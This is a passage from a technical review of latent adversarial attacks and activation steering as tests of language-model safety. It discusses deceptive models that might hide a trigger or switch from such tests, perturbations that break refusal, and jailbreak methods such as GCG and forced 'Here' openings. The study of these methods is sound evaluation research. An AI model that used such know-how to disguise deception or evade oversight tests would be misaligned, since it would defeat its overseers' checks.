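Both of Christiano's conditions also apply to the surgeon. A surgeon without limits violates the first, because it can make any agent write "passed" by pushing hard enough on the last layer. Jermyn therefore limits where and how far it may edit, and a comment under his post proposes penalizing it for the size of its edits. If the limits are too tight, the surgeon misses real failures, which violates the second condition. Jermyn notes that excessive freedom is easy to spot because the surgeon always wins. Overly tight limits are much harder to spot, because a surgeon that never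 wins may be facing a sound agent or may just be too weak.

He also said the method would fail if an agent in effect encrypted its internal calculations, so that no modest edit changed its behaviour predictably. Jermyn suspected that early deception would look like a training detector connected to a simple switch, and he hoped the surgeon would find the switch before the agent could disguise it. He thought it would be too late once a model was robustly deceptive. This is a bigger problem for testing than for training, because an evaluator usually gets a finished model and cannot intervene early.

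A reader of the post also worried that training against a surgeon might push the agent to keep its switch and move it just beyond the surgeon's reach. Jermyn agreed that this could happen, though he hoped it would be easier for the agent to become robust. If a developer has already trained a model against one kind of latent attack, an evaluator should therefore use another kind, or she may only be measuring how well the model learned to withstand the first.

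### Testing above the expected load

Jermyn proposed latent attacks as a way to train models. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) also argued for using them as a test, an idea he borrowed from engineering. Builders often give a building a factor of safety of about five, meaning they design it, and ideally test it, to hold five times the load it would carry when full. Casper would likewise test a language model under more stress than it will meet in use, by making small changes to its activations, or to its weights through a little extra training.

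His reason is that testing with prompts always leaves a gap between the failures developers find and the ones they don't. His example is Cygnet, a model Gray Swan AI released in 2024. He considered it state of the art and very robust, yet within about a day testers had found simple prompts that got it to explain how to make Molotov cocktails. Casper wants to shrink the gap and estimate its size. A list of known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) can help developers shrink the gap but is of little use for estimating its size.

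The comparison with buildings is useful but weaker than it sounds. Engineers know roughly how many people a floor will hold and can measure the test load in the same unit. For a model, the expected load is the largest push towards lying that any prompt could give its activations, and nobody knows how large that is. In the valve example, the model broke at 8 units. If the worst known prompt pushes the activations 2 units in the same direction, the factor of safety looks like 4. If an undiscovered prompt pushes them 7 units, the real factor is only about 1.1. This calculation also assumes that a unit of change does the same damage whether a prompt or an evaluator causes it.

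A floor that holds 500 people will hold 100, but a model that withstands an 8-unit push in one direction may fail under a 3-unit push in another, so evaluators also can't rely on one large push. They can, however, push a model until it fails as often as they like, because the perturbation ends with the run and doesn't damage the model.

### From a margin to a bound

A bolder claim is that latent attacks put a limit on what any prompt could do. The reasoning behind it is short. Take one layer, and let the state be the activations of all the prompt's tokens at that layer, since later layers read all of them. Let *B* be the set of states that the test allows, which are those within the perturbation budget ε of the original prompt's state. Then assume two things:

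1. Every prompt-reachable state in which the model lies is inside *B*.
2. The model does not lie in any state inside *B*.

If both assumptions hold, no prompt makes the model lie, because any prompt that did would produce a state inside *B* (the first assumption), where the model is honest (the second). The argument is valid, but a latent attack establishes neither assumption.

The first one, containment, is usually a guess. An evaluator may choose ε because it matches earlier work or because the text stays coherent, but neither reason ensures that *B* contains the harmful states. The trigger state in the RSA-2048 example could lie far outside a modest budget. Prompt length is a more basic problem. An 11-token prompt has 11 activations at a layer and a 200-token prompt has 200, so no change to the shorter prompt's activations can reproduce the longer prompt's state. The evaluator would have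 to start from prompts of every length or argue that short prompts can stand in for long ones.

She could raise ε to make containment more likely, but a larger budget makes it harder for a good model to pass. Suppose a thoroughly honest model breaks under a perturbation of 20 units, and a dishonest model has a trigger state 30 units away that smaller perturbations don't expose. With any budget large enough to reach the trigger, the honest model will fail too. Christiano's two conditions can hold together only if some budget is large enough to expose the dishonest model but small enough for the honest one to pass. Whether such a budget exists depends on the models, and the argument from engineering is based on the assumption that it does.

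The second assumption fails because the search is heuristic. Let *W* be the highest probability of lying that any prompt can cause, and *V* the highest that any perturbation inside *B* can cause. If containment held, *W* would be no greater than *V*, but the evaluator knows neither number. Suppose her worst prompt made the model lie 30% of the time and her worst perturbation 45%. These figures are only lower bounds on *W* and *V*, so *W* need not lie between them. For example, *W* could be 90% if *V* is 95% and her search missed the stronger attacks.

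Attacks likewise give only an upper bound on the minimum breaking perturbation, because a failed attack doesn't show that every perturbation of that size would fail.

| Result | Minimum breaking perturbation | Worst case over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt makes the model lie 30% of the time | Nothing certain | At least 30% |
| A latent attack of 8 units succeeds | At most 8 units | Nothing certain |
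| A latent search up to 8 units fails | Nothing certain | Nothing certain |
| A proof that no perturbation up to 8 units succeeds | More than 8 units | No lies from prompts whose states lie within 8 units |

Only the last row gives a floor, and proving it requires an argument that covers every perturbation at once. In the valve example, the honest answer starts with a lead of 4 in log-odds. If someone proved that the lead can never shrink by more than 1 per unit of perturbation length, no perturbation shorter than 4 units could close it.

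The obvious way to prove such a limit is to multiply together the most that each layer could amplify a change. Suppose the attack is at layer 15 of 32, and each of the 17 remaining layers could at most double a change. The combined limit is 2¹⁷, or about 131,000. If each unit of change at the top layer can reduce the honest answer's lead by at most 1 point, the guaranteed floor is 4 / 131,000, or about 0.00003 units. The attack showed that the true value is at most 8, so the evaluator would know only that it lies between 0.00003 and 8, a range too wide to be of much use.

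### A graded proxy

In his talk, Casper presented the hypothesis that a model's robustness to small changes in its activations and weights can predict its robustness to prompt attacks that are hard to foresee. He was planning to test this with Zora Che, and Che, Casper and colleagues went on to do so with 65 models. If the hypothesis is right, a latent attack test is a graded proxy for robustness to prompts. Models that break easily under latent attack would also tend to break more easily under prompts, even if some harmful states lie outside the budget.

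This is a reasonable reply, and it is closer to what engineers do than the talk of bounds. Engineers trust a safety factor of five because buildings designed to it have rarely collapsed over many years, not because anyone has proved it is enough for every building. Latent attacks need a similar record. Suppose that 80% of past models that later lied under some prompt had broken under attacks smaller than 8 units, compared with 20% of those that never lied. If a new model survived an 8-unit attack, the odds that it would lie under some prompt would fall by a factor of four. Someone who began with a 50% estimate should lower it to 20%.

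A true bound requires much more. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) for a system trained through debate. Its upper bound on the system's errors depends on a list of assumptions, and maintaining the bound in deployment requires continuous training. The sketch therefore applies mainly to low-stakes uses, where a few mistakes do no lasting harm. It adds that sufficiently strong methods for eliciting bad contexts might make the system robust in more situations. Latent attacks are a candidate, but the searches fail so often that it is hard to call them sufficiently strong yet.

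### What an evaluator could claim about a closed model

Suppose an evaluator can access the internals of a closed model, which the public can reach only by sending text. She finds that perturbing its activations by 8 units makes it report that a failed valve passed. This shows that the model can lie fluently from a state that close to its honest one, but not that any prompt would make it lie. If the weights leaked, an attacker could run the same attack, so her test would measure that threat directly.

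If the attack fails, she needs to describe the search as well as the result. For example, she might report that projected gradient descent at four layers, with 20 restarts per question, found no clean break up to 24 units, but that the same search broke a deliberately dishonest model at 5 units and the developer's previous release at 12. Breaking the dishonest model shows that the search can find a break when there is one, though that model may be easier to break than one that learned to hide its dishonesty. The comparison with the previous release shows only that the new model resists this search better, but the developer can use that result as a baseline. If the next version breaks at 6 units, the developer has reason to find out what changed before releasing it.

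The evaluator still couldn't rule out that some prompt will make the model lie. She also couldn't say how unlikely that is until someone has measured how often models with similar scores lie in response to prompts.

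## The case that easy breakage shows shallow training

Some researchers think a successful latent attack is informative whether or not any prompt could do the same. They argue that if a small push on the activations turns refusals into harmful answers, safety training must have changed what the model writes but left its internal states close to ones that lead to harm. Gu and colleagues make this argument most directly. They suspect that current methods are shallow, meaning that they mostly change the probabilities of outputs without rebuilding the activations behind them, so safe behaviour holds only while nothing disturbs those activations.

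"Shallow" is also used in another sense. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) recounts that Qi and colleagues called safety training shallow because it mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A language model tends to continue what it has begun, so a reply that opens by complying will probably go on complying. This is a separate fault from the one Gu and colleagues claim to find in activations, and a model could have either without the other.

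### Attacking every layer in turn

Gu and colleagues tested 12 open models, which had between 28 and 80 layers, on the first 100 harmful requests in AdvBench. For each request, they added a perturbation to the activation at one layer every time the model was about to write a token, and they repeated this for each layer in turn. The models have 432 layers in total, so the experiment produced 43,200 attacked replies. Another model, QwQ-32B, judged whether each reply was harmful.

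Gu and colleagues' basic method, the activation steering attack, draws a random vector and rescales it so that its entries have the same mean and spread as the activation's. They describe the resulting shifts as minor, although the rescaling makes the perturbation as long as the activation. The rescaling does keep the text readable. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replies had an average perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) of about 623,000 without it and 702 with it, compared with 886 for the original replies.

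They report two scores. Let *A*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ be 1 if the attack on request *i* at layer *l* succeeds and 0 if it fails. With *N* requests,

success at any layer = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxₗ *A*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

success at the best single layer = maxₗ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *A*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

The any-layer score counts a request as broken if a perturbation at any one layer succeeds. The best-layer score is the highest success rate at any single layer. If a model had three layers and each of three requests broke at a different layer, the any-layer score would be 100% and the best-layer score 33%.

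Gu and colleagues also tried a gradient-based perturbation. They took the opening of a reply, such as "Here are steps to make a bomb", computed the gradient of the model's loss on that text with respect to the activation, and kept only the sign of each entry. They ran this separately with a harmful opening and a refusal as the target text. Each cell below gives the any-layer score, then the best-layer score. "Base" is the model before its developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, and "Instruct" is the model afterwards.

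| Model | Random | Gradient, harmful target | Gradient, refusal target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B Base | 0.96 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct | 0.89 / 0.45 | 1.00 / 0.74 | 0.73 / 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Base | 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.99 / 0.64 | 0.92 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0.96 / 0.41 | 0.99 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.49 |

The case for shallow training rests on comparing the Base and Instruct rows. Without an attack, the Instruct models almost never complied with harmful requests. Under random perturbation, the any-layer score was 0.96 for Llama Instruct and 0.99 for the version with no safety training, so the perturbation removed most of the difference that training had made.

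Gu and colleagues also combined their method with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens to add to the prompt. With a short search, GCG alone succeeded on 14% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the combination succeeded on 93%. They conclude that the perturbation makes prompt attacks easier. But random perturbation alone had already reached 96% on that model in the main experiment, so GCG may have contributed nothing to the combined result.

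### Training on the failures

If models break easily because training does not account for their activations, training on perturbed activations should help. Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 cases from eight models in which a perturbation had turned a safe reply into a harmful one, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing. Their method, layer-wise adversarial patch training, adds a random perturbation at the layer where the model failed and trains the model to still give its original safe reply. It is a form of latent adversarial training that uses random perturbations instead of optimised ones.

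The training lasted only 20 steps. Afterwards they averaged the new weights with the old ones:

final weights = λ × trained weights + (1 − λ) × original weights

They chose the largest λ, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within 0.05 of the original. They measured the effect by averaging the attack success rate across the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours.

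| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | λ | Maths accuracy (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.76 → 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.91 → 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.82 → 0.79 |

The weak result for Llama-3.1-8B may be poor evidence about the training, because the final model was 90% the original. The pattern was similar on other sets of harmful requests. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of harmful replies on HEx-PHI fell from 62.8% to 15.7%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate on 420 unused AdvBench requests barely moved, from 45.5% to 44.5%.

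These results show that a little training makes some models more resistant to random noise in their activations. They don't show that the training made safety deep, since the test used the same kind of perturbation as the training. The most vulnerable layer also moved, from layer 14 to layer 19 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The July 2026 version of *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues) reports that the most vulnerable layer is unstable in general and moves after robustness training. An evaluator who found a weak layer in one release would have to search every layer again in the next.

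### Random vectors and harmless concepts

Gu and colleagues were trying to break their models, whereas Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, studied how refusal changes when someone steers a model for an innocent reason, such as changing its writing style. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories. Without steering, their models refused every request. To steer a model, they added one fixed vector to the activations at one layer, for every token of the prompt and the reply, and set the vector's length as a multiple of the average activation length at that layer.

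*The Rogue Scalpel* (ICLR 2026) used steering strengths in its main test that barely lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. At those strengths, steering with a random vector produced a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B 4.6% of the time and from Qwen2.5-7B 3.8% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the request. For Llama it was 13% on fraud and deception but 0.1% on economic harm. The conference abstract reports that random steering raises harmful compliance from 0% to 1–13%, while the 2025 preprint gave 2–27%, so it matters which version a quoted number comes from.

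Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, many of which match a recognisable concept. The concepts were mostly harmless, yet the average compliance rate was again 4.6%. Of 1,000 directions, 353 made Llama comply with at least five harmful requests, as did 387 of 1,000 random vectors. One of the most damaging directions stood for "brand identity". When they steered with it through a company's public interface, at the default settings, the model wrote a scam email it would normally have refused.

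A direction that made a model comply with one request usually failed on others, which makes it hard to screen for dangerous directions in advance. Korznikov and colleagues still built a single vector that, on most models, raised compliance well above the rate for random directions, even on requests they hadn't used to build it.

Vectors built for a particular trait can do much more damage. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), which covers six models from three families, found that a vector for "self-awareness" raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of answering harmful requests from 4% to 42%. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors learned from harmless data, meant to make a model more compliant or make it write in the data format JSON, also weakened refusal. The paper presents this as evidence for shallow alignment.

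### One try or thirty

Gu and colleagues broke 89% of requests on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with random perturbations, while a random vector in Korznikov and colleagues' test broke 3.8% on the same model. Much of the gap comes from counting. Gu and colleagues' any-layer score gives the attack one try per layer, which is 28 tries for this model. If each try succeeded independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success would be

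1 − (1 − *q*)²⁸

At *q* = 3.8%, this is 66%. The true figure would be lower, because some requests are much easier to break than others and extra tries on the easy ones are wasted. Gu and colleagues' perturbations were also larger, and the two teams used different requests and judges. Still, nearly the same model can have a success rate that sounds negligible or alarming, depending on how it is measured.

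Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Gu and colleagues' judge, QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 replies, more than the two alternatives they tried. Suppose it wrongly marked 5% of perturbed but harmless replies as harmful. With independent errors over 28 layers, 76% of requests would have at least one reply marked harmful, and so count as broken, even if the model never wrote anything harmful. The real effect is probably smaller, since the judge flagged very few of the Instruct models' unperturbed replies and may repeat the same mistake on the same request. Korznikov and colleagues checked a sample of 100 replies that their judge had marked harmful and found that 94 were, so their lower numbers are easier to trust.

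The best-layer score is less affected, but it is also the largest of 28 measurements. If every layer had a true success rate of 35%, chance variation over 100 requests could easily raise the highest measured rate to about 45%, the figure reported for Qwen. Layers probably differ, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The any-layer score is still the right measure of the threat from someone who has stolen a model's weights, because they can try every layer and use the best of 28 tries. But it is a poor measure of how close a typical activation lies to a harmful one.

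### Damage or direction

The shallow-training argument depends on the perturbation moving the model towards a harmful state that was already nearby, but the perturbation may instead simply damage whatever computation produces the refusal. Gu and colleagues' refusal experiment suggests the second explanation. A perturbation built from the text of a refusal should, if anything, make the model refuse more, yet it broke refusal on 73% of requests to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in at least one layer, and on 28% in the best single layer.

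As printed, the formula adds the gradient of the loss on the target text, and a small step in that direction makes the target less probable. Gu and colleagues describe the harmful text as the goal of the attack, so the plus sign may be a mistake. If it isn't, the refusal-based perturbation pushed the model away from refusing, and its success is unsurprising. But then the perturbation built from harmful text pushed the model away from the harmful answer, and it still succeeded on every request. Either way, a perturbation that should have made the model safer succeeded on most of the requests. The steps are probably too large for the gradient to predict their effect, which is a reason to suspect that they damaged the model.

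Gu and colleagues also report that perturbation makes the model's original safe reply less probable. That would happen even if the perturbation just scrambled the model, so this evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Damage doesn't explain everything, though. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the refusal-based push did worse than a random one (0.73 against 0.89 at any layer), so direction made some difference. According to the abstract of *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steering can raise the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, depending on the trait. Random damage is unlikely to make a model that much safer. The paper attributes the effect to overlap between the steering vectors and the part of activation space that governs refusal. Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no overlap between their 30 most harmful concept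 directions and a known refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.027. Both results may be right, since the vectors came from different methods and a vector can miss one refusal direction while overlapping with others.

Damage would lead to harmful answers rather than silence because a model usually helps with a request and refuses only when it notices something wrong. *Steering Externalities* traces the loss of refusal to two changes. Steering makes a reply less likely to open with a refusal, and it makes the activations for harmful requests look more like those for harmless ones. Without the opening refusal, the model answers the request as it would any other. This is shallowness in Qi and colleagues' sense, and it doesn't require that harmful states are close to safe ones.

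A model that stops refusing when it is damaged is a problem for whoever deploys it, whatever the explanation turns out to be. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists ordinary disturbances that may weaken safety behaviour, such as hardware faults and quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. A developer who plans to quantise a model therefore has good reason to know whether random noise makes it stop refusing.

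### A test that nearly every model fails

Kaur's calculation showed that a test is evidence only if safe and unsafe models respond to it differently. Gu and colleagues' gradient attack scores 0.99 or 1.00 at any layer on all four models in the table, including the two without safety training. At the best single layer, it broke Llama Instruct more often (0.82) than Llama Base (0.64).

A defender of the shallow-training view could reply that trained and untrained models break alike because safety training makes no difference once someone reaches inside the model. But they would also break alike if the perturbation were strong enough to break any model, just as steel and wooden bridges both collapse under a heavy enough load. Only smaller perturbations can distinguish the two explanations. If training achieved nothing internally, trained and untrained models should respond alike to every perturbation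 large enough to have an effect, but if the test was too harsh, a difference should appear as the perturbation gets smaller.

The choice of random vectors also changes the ranking. Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with three random seeds, which determine the vectors drawn.

| Seed | Base, best layer | Instruct, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 45 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
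| 48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Seed 42, used for the main results, makes the Instruct model look much more robust. With seed 48, it looks less robust than the version with no safety training. The any-layer scores hardly changed, but they were all at least 0.92, so they had little room to change.

Korznikov and colleagues had a similar difficulty with doses. On a single request, Falcon3-7B was most vulnerable at 0.75 times the average activation length, where 3% of random vectors succeeded, and larger doses made its text incoherent. Llama-3.1-8B reached 18%, but only at twice the average activation length. Which model is more fragile depends on whether one compares doses or success rates.

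### Whether safety training reaches the activations

Gu and colleagues infer from the breakage that training left the activations largely as they were. *MENTIS* (2026) checked this more directly by comparing activations before and after preference training, in which a model learns to favour replies that people rate more highly. If that training had only added a filter for harmful requests, the activations should have changed most on those requests. In all four model architectures tested, the paper's measure of change in internal directions was larger on safe prompts. *MENTIS* concludes that the updates "are not merely shallow safety filters", though it doesn't claim that the changes on safe prompts cause the safer behaviour.

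This weakens the claim that training leaves a model's internals alone, but it doesn't refute the claim that harmful states are close by. Training could change the internals a great deal and still leave a model that gives a harmful answer after a modest perturbation. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reaches a similar judgement about the wider literature. Studies have found localised components associated with refusal in some models, which fits the idea that part of refusal is a separable module, but they don't show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

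Gu and colleagues seem to have become more careful too. In the 2025 version of their abstract, they blamed the failures on "the shallow nature of existing alignment methods". In the 2026 version, they described a "robustness gap" and gave no cause.

A fairer test of the thesis would compare refusal with behaviour that did not come from safety training. Korznikov and colleagues come closest. Llama's MMLU scores fell by less than one point at a dose of noise that broke 4.6% of refusals, which suggests refusal is the more fragile of the two. But exam answers can change from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so a small net fall can hide many changed answers, whereas a model that starts at 0% harmful replies can only get worse. Counting every changed exam answer would fix this. If the same dose changed about 5% of exam answers, refusal would be no more fragile than the model's ordinary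 knowledge, and there would be little reason to single out safety training as shallow.

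## The case that steered states say little about prompts

Noise that makes a model stop refusing is a problem for anyone who quantises the model or fears that its weights will leak. It is less clearly a problem for the seller of a closed model, whose customers can only send text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu raise this objection in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They cite Gu and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues among the work suggesting that safety training is brittle, and argue that steering almost surely puts a model into a state that no prompt can produce.

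### A list of points in a continuous space

An activation is prompt-reachable if some prompt, run through the model without tampering, produces exactly that vector. A prompt here is any string of tokens that fits in the model's context window, even if it makes no sense. A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space, so the paper's title means that prompts do not produce the activations that steering produces.

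One could list every possible prompt, and each prompt produces one activation per token at a given layer, so the activations that prompts can reach also form a list. The space around them is continuous. Suppose the reachable states were the whole numbers on a line, and someone started at 7 and added a number drawn from a normal distribution. The chance of landing exactly on a whole number would be zero, even though there are infinitely many of them. The same is true of a list of points in 4,096 dimensions, and Mishra and colleagues call the space between the points "holes". "Almost surely" means that the probability is 1, although exceptions may exist.

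### How the proof works

The proof extends a theorem by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, which says that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same last-token activation. Let *a*(*s*) be the activation for prompt *s*, and for two prompts define

*h*(θ) = ‖*a*(*s*) − *a*(*s*′)‖²

where θ stands for the model's weights. This is zero exactly when the two activations coincide. A transformer built from smooth components is a real-analytic function of its weights, which means that near any point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw misses it with probability 1. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that tells the two prompts apart. Developers start training from random weights,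 which miss the thin set, and a further argument shows that a finite number of gradient steps almost surely won't move the weights onto it.

Steering adds a vector *v*, and the function becomes

*g*(θ, *v*) = ‖*a*(*s*′) − *a*(*s*) − *v*‖²

At *v* = 0, *g* equals *h*, which isn't zero everywhere, so *g* isn't either. For any given pair of prompts, an exact match therefore has probability zero when the weights and the vector are random. There are only countably many pairs, so the probability that at least one of them matches exactly is also zero.

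Real steering vectors aren't random, though. An average-difference vector depends on the same weights that produce the activations, so the two could conceivably cancel. Mishra and colleagues rule this out with a second construction, which requires at least two examples in each set, some variation in their lengths, and no position at which every example in a set has the same token. They say these conditions hold for all practical example sets. But the last condition, as written, often fails because chat formats usually end every prompt with the same marker. The step that relies on it seems to need only a weaker condition, so the conclusion probably stands.

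A third theorem covers a vector chosen to match another prompt's activation at one token. If the evaluator keeps adding the same vector, the match almost surely breaks at the next token. The theorem doesn't cover optimised attacks that use a different vector at every token, but the counting intuition still applies, because the optimiser moves through a continuum and would have to stop exactly on one of the countably many points that prompts can produce.

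### Looking for the missing prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until one produces the observed activation, fixes that token and moves on to the next position. Mishra and colleagues ran it on three chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using ten prompts for each of two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusal and one that gives the model an "evil" persona. SIPIT recovered the prompts from natural activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers instead chose the token with the closest activation at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, which the model answered as it normally would.

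This search considers only prompts of the same length, so the researchers also put between 1 and 64 examples of harmful compliance in front of the request. At 32 and 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often stopped refusing, but its activations had moved further from the steered ones. Even when the model copied a steered reply word for word, as instructed, its activations didn't match the steered ones.

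The theorem assumes unlimited numerical precision, but computers round. Mishra and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on a 4-bit version of the same Llama model and got similar results. Research on unsteered prompts also suggests that moderate rounding rarely gives different prompts the same activation. Nikolaou and colleagues found that no two of 100,000 prompts produced the same activation, and storing the weights at 8 or 4 bits created no such pairs. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) rounded the activations themselves and found no matching pairs at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

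Rounding undermines the counting argument for long prompts, because a real computer can represent only finitely many activations. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, or about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸, values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 3,946 tokens than that, so some of them must share an activation. This doesn't show that a prompt can produce any particular steered state, and matching a whole sequence of activations remains far harder than matching one.

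### Steerable and exploitable

Mishra and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure how easily a model can be steered separately from how easily users can exploit it through prompts. They argue that failure under steering shows that the model is sensitive to internal changes, and is evidence of a risk from users only if users can modify activations.

A very simple attack that forces the model's reply to begin with the word "Here" illustrates the gap. On 572 harmful requests, it raised the share that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99% for steering. A version of the model with latent adversarial training answered none of the requests, with or without the attack, but answered 91% under steering. Judging that version by steering alone would badly underrate its resistance to this attack.

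However, this result covers only one model and one prompt attack. In the other six models tested, both attacks succeeded on at least 77% of requests, as judged by a string match for refusal phrases. Finding out how often the two kinds of weakness occur together across many models requires measurement, because a theorem about exact matches cannot establish it.

### Unreachable by a billionth of a unit

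The theorem holds for a steering vector of any length above zero. Suppose an evaluator adds a vector a billionth of a unit long to the pump activation. Almost surely, no prompt produces the resulting state, yet the model will give the same answer as before. Being unreachable therefore doesn't make a steered state irrelevant, since even states practically identical to natural ones can be unreachable.

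Mishra and colleagues found an exact match impractical because models process several prompts at once for speed, which slightly changes the activations. They instead counted a token as a match if its activation was about ten times closer to the target than the next best token's. The rule is sensible, but it replaces the theorem's question about exact matches with one about distance.

The distance between a steered state and the states that prompts produce matters because a model's behaviour changes gradually. In the valve example, a push of 12 units in the steepest direction gives the lie a lead of 2 in log-odds. If that lead can't change by more than 0.5 per unit, the model will also prefer the lie in every state less than 4 units from the steered one. A prompt that produces any of these states makes the model lie without reproducing the steered state. The paper leaves the distance between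 steered and natural states to future work.

Its experiments do contain a hint, since the natural state closest to a steered one was usually that of the original prompt, even at high doses. That sounds as if steering leads away from everything natural, but it is what one would expect in a space with so many dimensions. Suppose another prompt's activation lies *d* units from the original, and the angle between its direction and the push is φ. The push brings the model closer to that activation than to the original only once its length exceeds

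*d* / (2 cos φ)

A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the direction from the original prompt's state to another prompt's. At that cosine, the push has to be 32 times as long as the distance between the two prompts before the steered state is as close to the other prompt as to the original. Steering vectors are less random than that, but the steered state can easily stay closest to the original prompt even after a long push.

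### Different states, same behaviour

An evaluator worried about lies cares whether a prompt can make the model lie, whether or not it produces the same internal state as steering. In the sceptics' own experiment, the 64-example prompts led Llama to comply with harmful requests while its internal states were unlike the steered ones. Prompts can therefore produce a behaviour even when they can't produce a particular state.

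A growing distance from the steered state also doesn't prove that the prompts worked in a different way. Steering might move the activation 8 units in a harmful direction, while a long prompt moves it the same 8 units plus another 30 in unrelated directions, because it adds thousands of words of context. The prompted state would then be 30 units from the steered state, and the original state only 8, even though the prompt reproduced the harmful part of the shift exactly. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the shift along the steering vector as well as the total distance.

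Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show that many different interventions produce indistinguishable behaviour. For small changes, steering with a vector *v* at strength α shifts the token scores by roughly α*Jv*, where the matrix *J* holds the slope of every score with respect to the activation. Adding a vector *w* with *Jw* close to zero therefore changes the state but leaves the output almost the same. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common ways of editing activations, including average-difference vectors, often move them outside their natural distribution. The theorem does not distinguish between the cases they call harmless, where later layers ignore the unnatural part, and those they call pernicious, where it switches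 on pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that GPT-type transformers are almost always surjective, so some input produces any given output. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because their inputs are continuous vectors and text provides only a discrete set of them. They also stress that such an input may exist without anyone being able to find it, so failed searches are limited evidence for the sceptics. Mishra and colleagues optimised up to 15 continuous vectors placed before a prompt, and these also failed to reproduce the steered replies. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem doesn't cover that exact arrangement, but the attempt may have failed because the search was weak, not because no such vectors exist.

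### Measured distances

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) made the most direct measurement in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They gave two models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. A second prompt hid the task by shuffling the answers among the examples. The difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token is the change that seeing the task naturally produces. They then steered the model on the shuffled prompt with a function vector, an average of the outputs of attention heads that carry the task. The table gives each effect as a share of the gain from copying in the unshuffled prompt's activations at that layer and every later one.

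| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Median natural change | 2.74 units | 0.78 units |
| Length of the steering vector | 210.80 units | 20.22 units |
| Effect of the steering vector | 54% | 82% |
| Effect after shrinking it to the natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Effect of copying in the natural activation at that layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change, and at natural length they had almost no effect. This supports the sceptics better than the theorem does, because it concerns how far steering moves the activations. If vectors that induce lying behave the same way, a test that uses them will provide little evidence about how models respond to prompts.

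The ratios need careful interpretation, though. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model, and picked settings where steering worked well. The last row also shows that copying in the natural activation at a single layer had no effect. The model evidently picks up the task through other tokens or later layers, so the natural change at this one place may be small because little of the task processing happens there. Dividing by that small change would make the steering vector look very large.

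The same paper has an example in which a modest edit works. Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down its position after each one. They then changed the activation for one written position so that it encoded a different position, without changing the written token. They based the size of the edit on the average difference between activations for the two positions. On two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited position in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. A prompt seems unlikely to produce this mismatch between token and activation, but the edit still showed how the model uses that activation.

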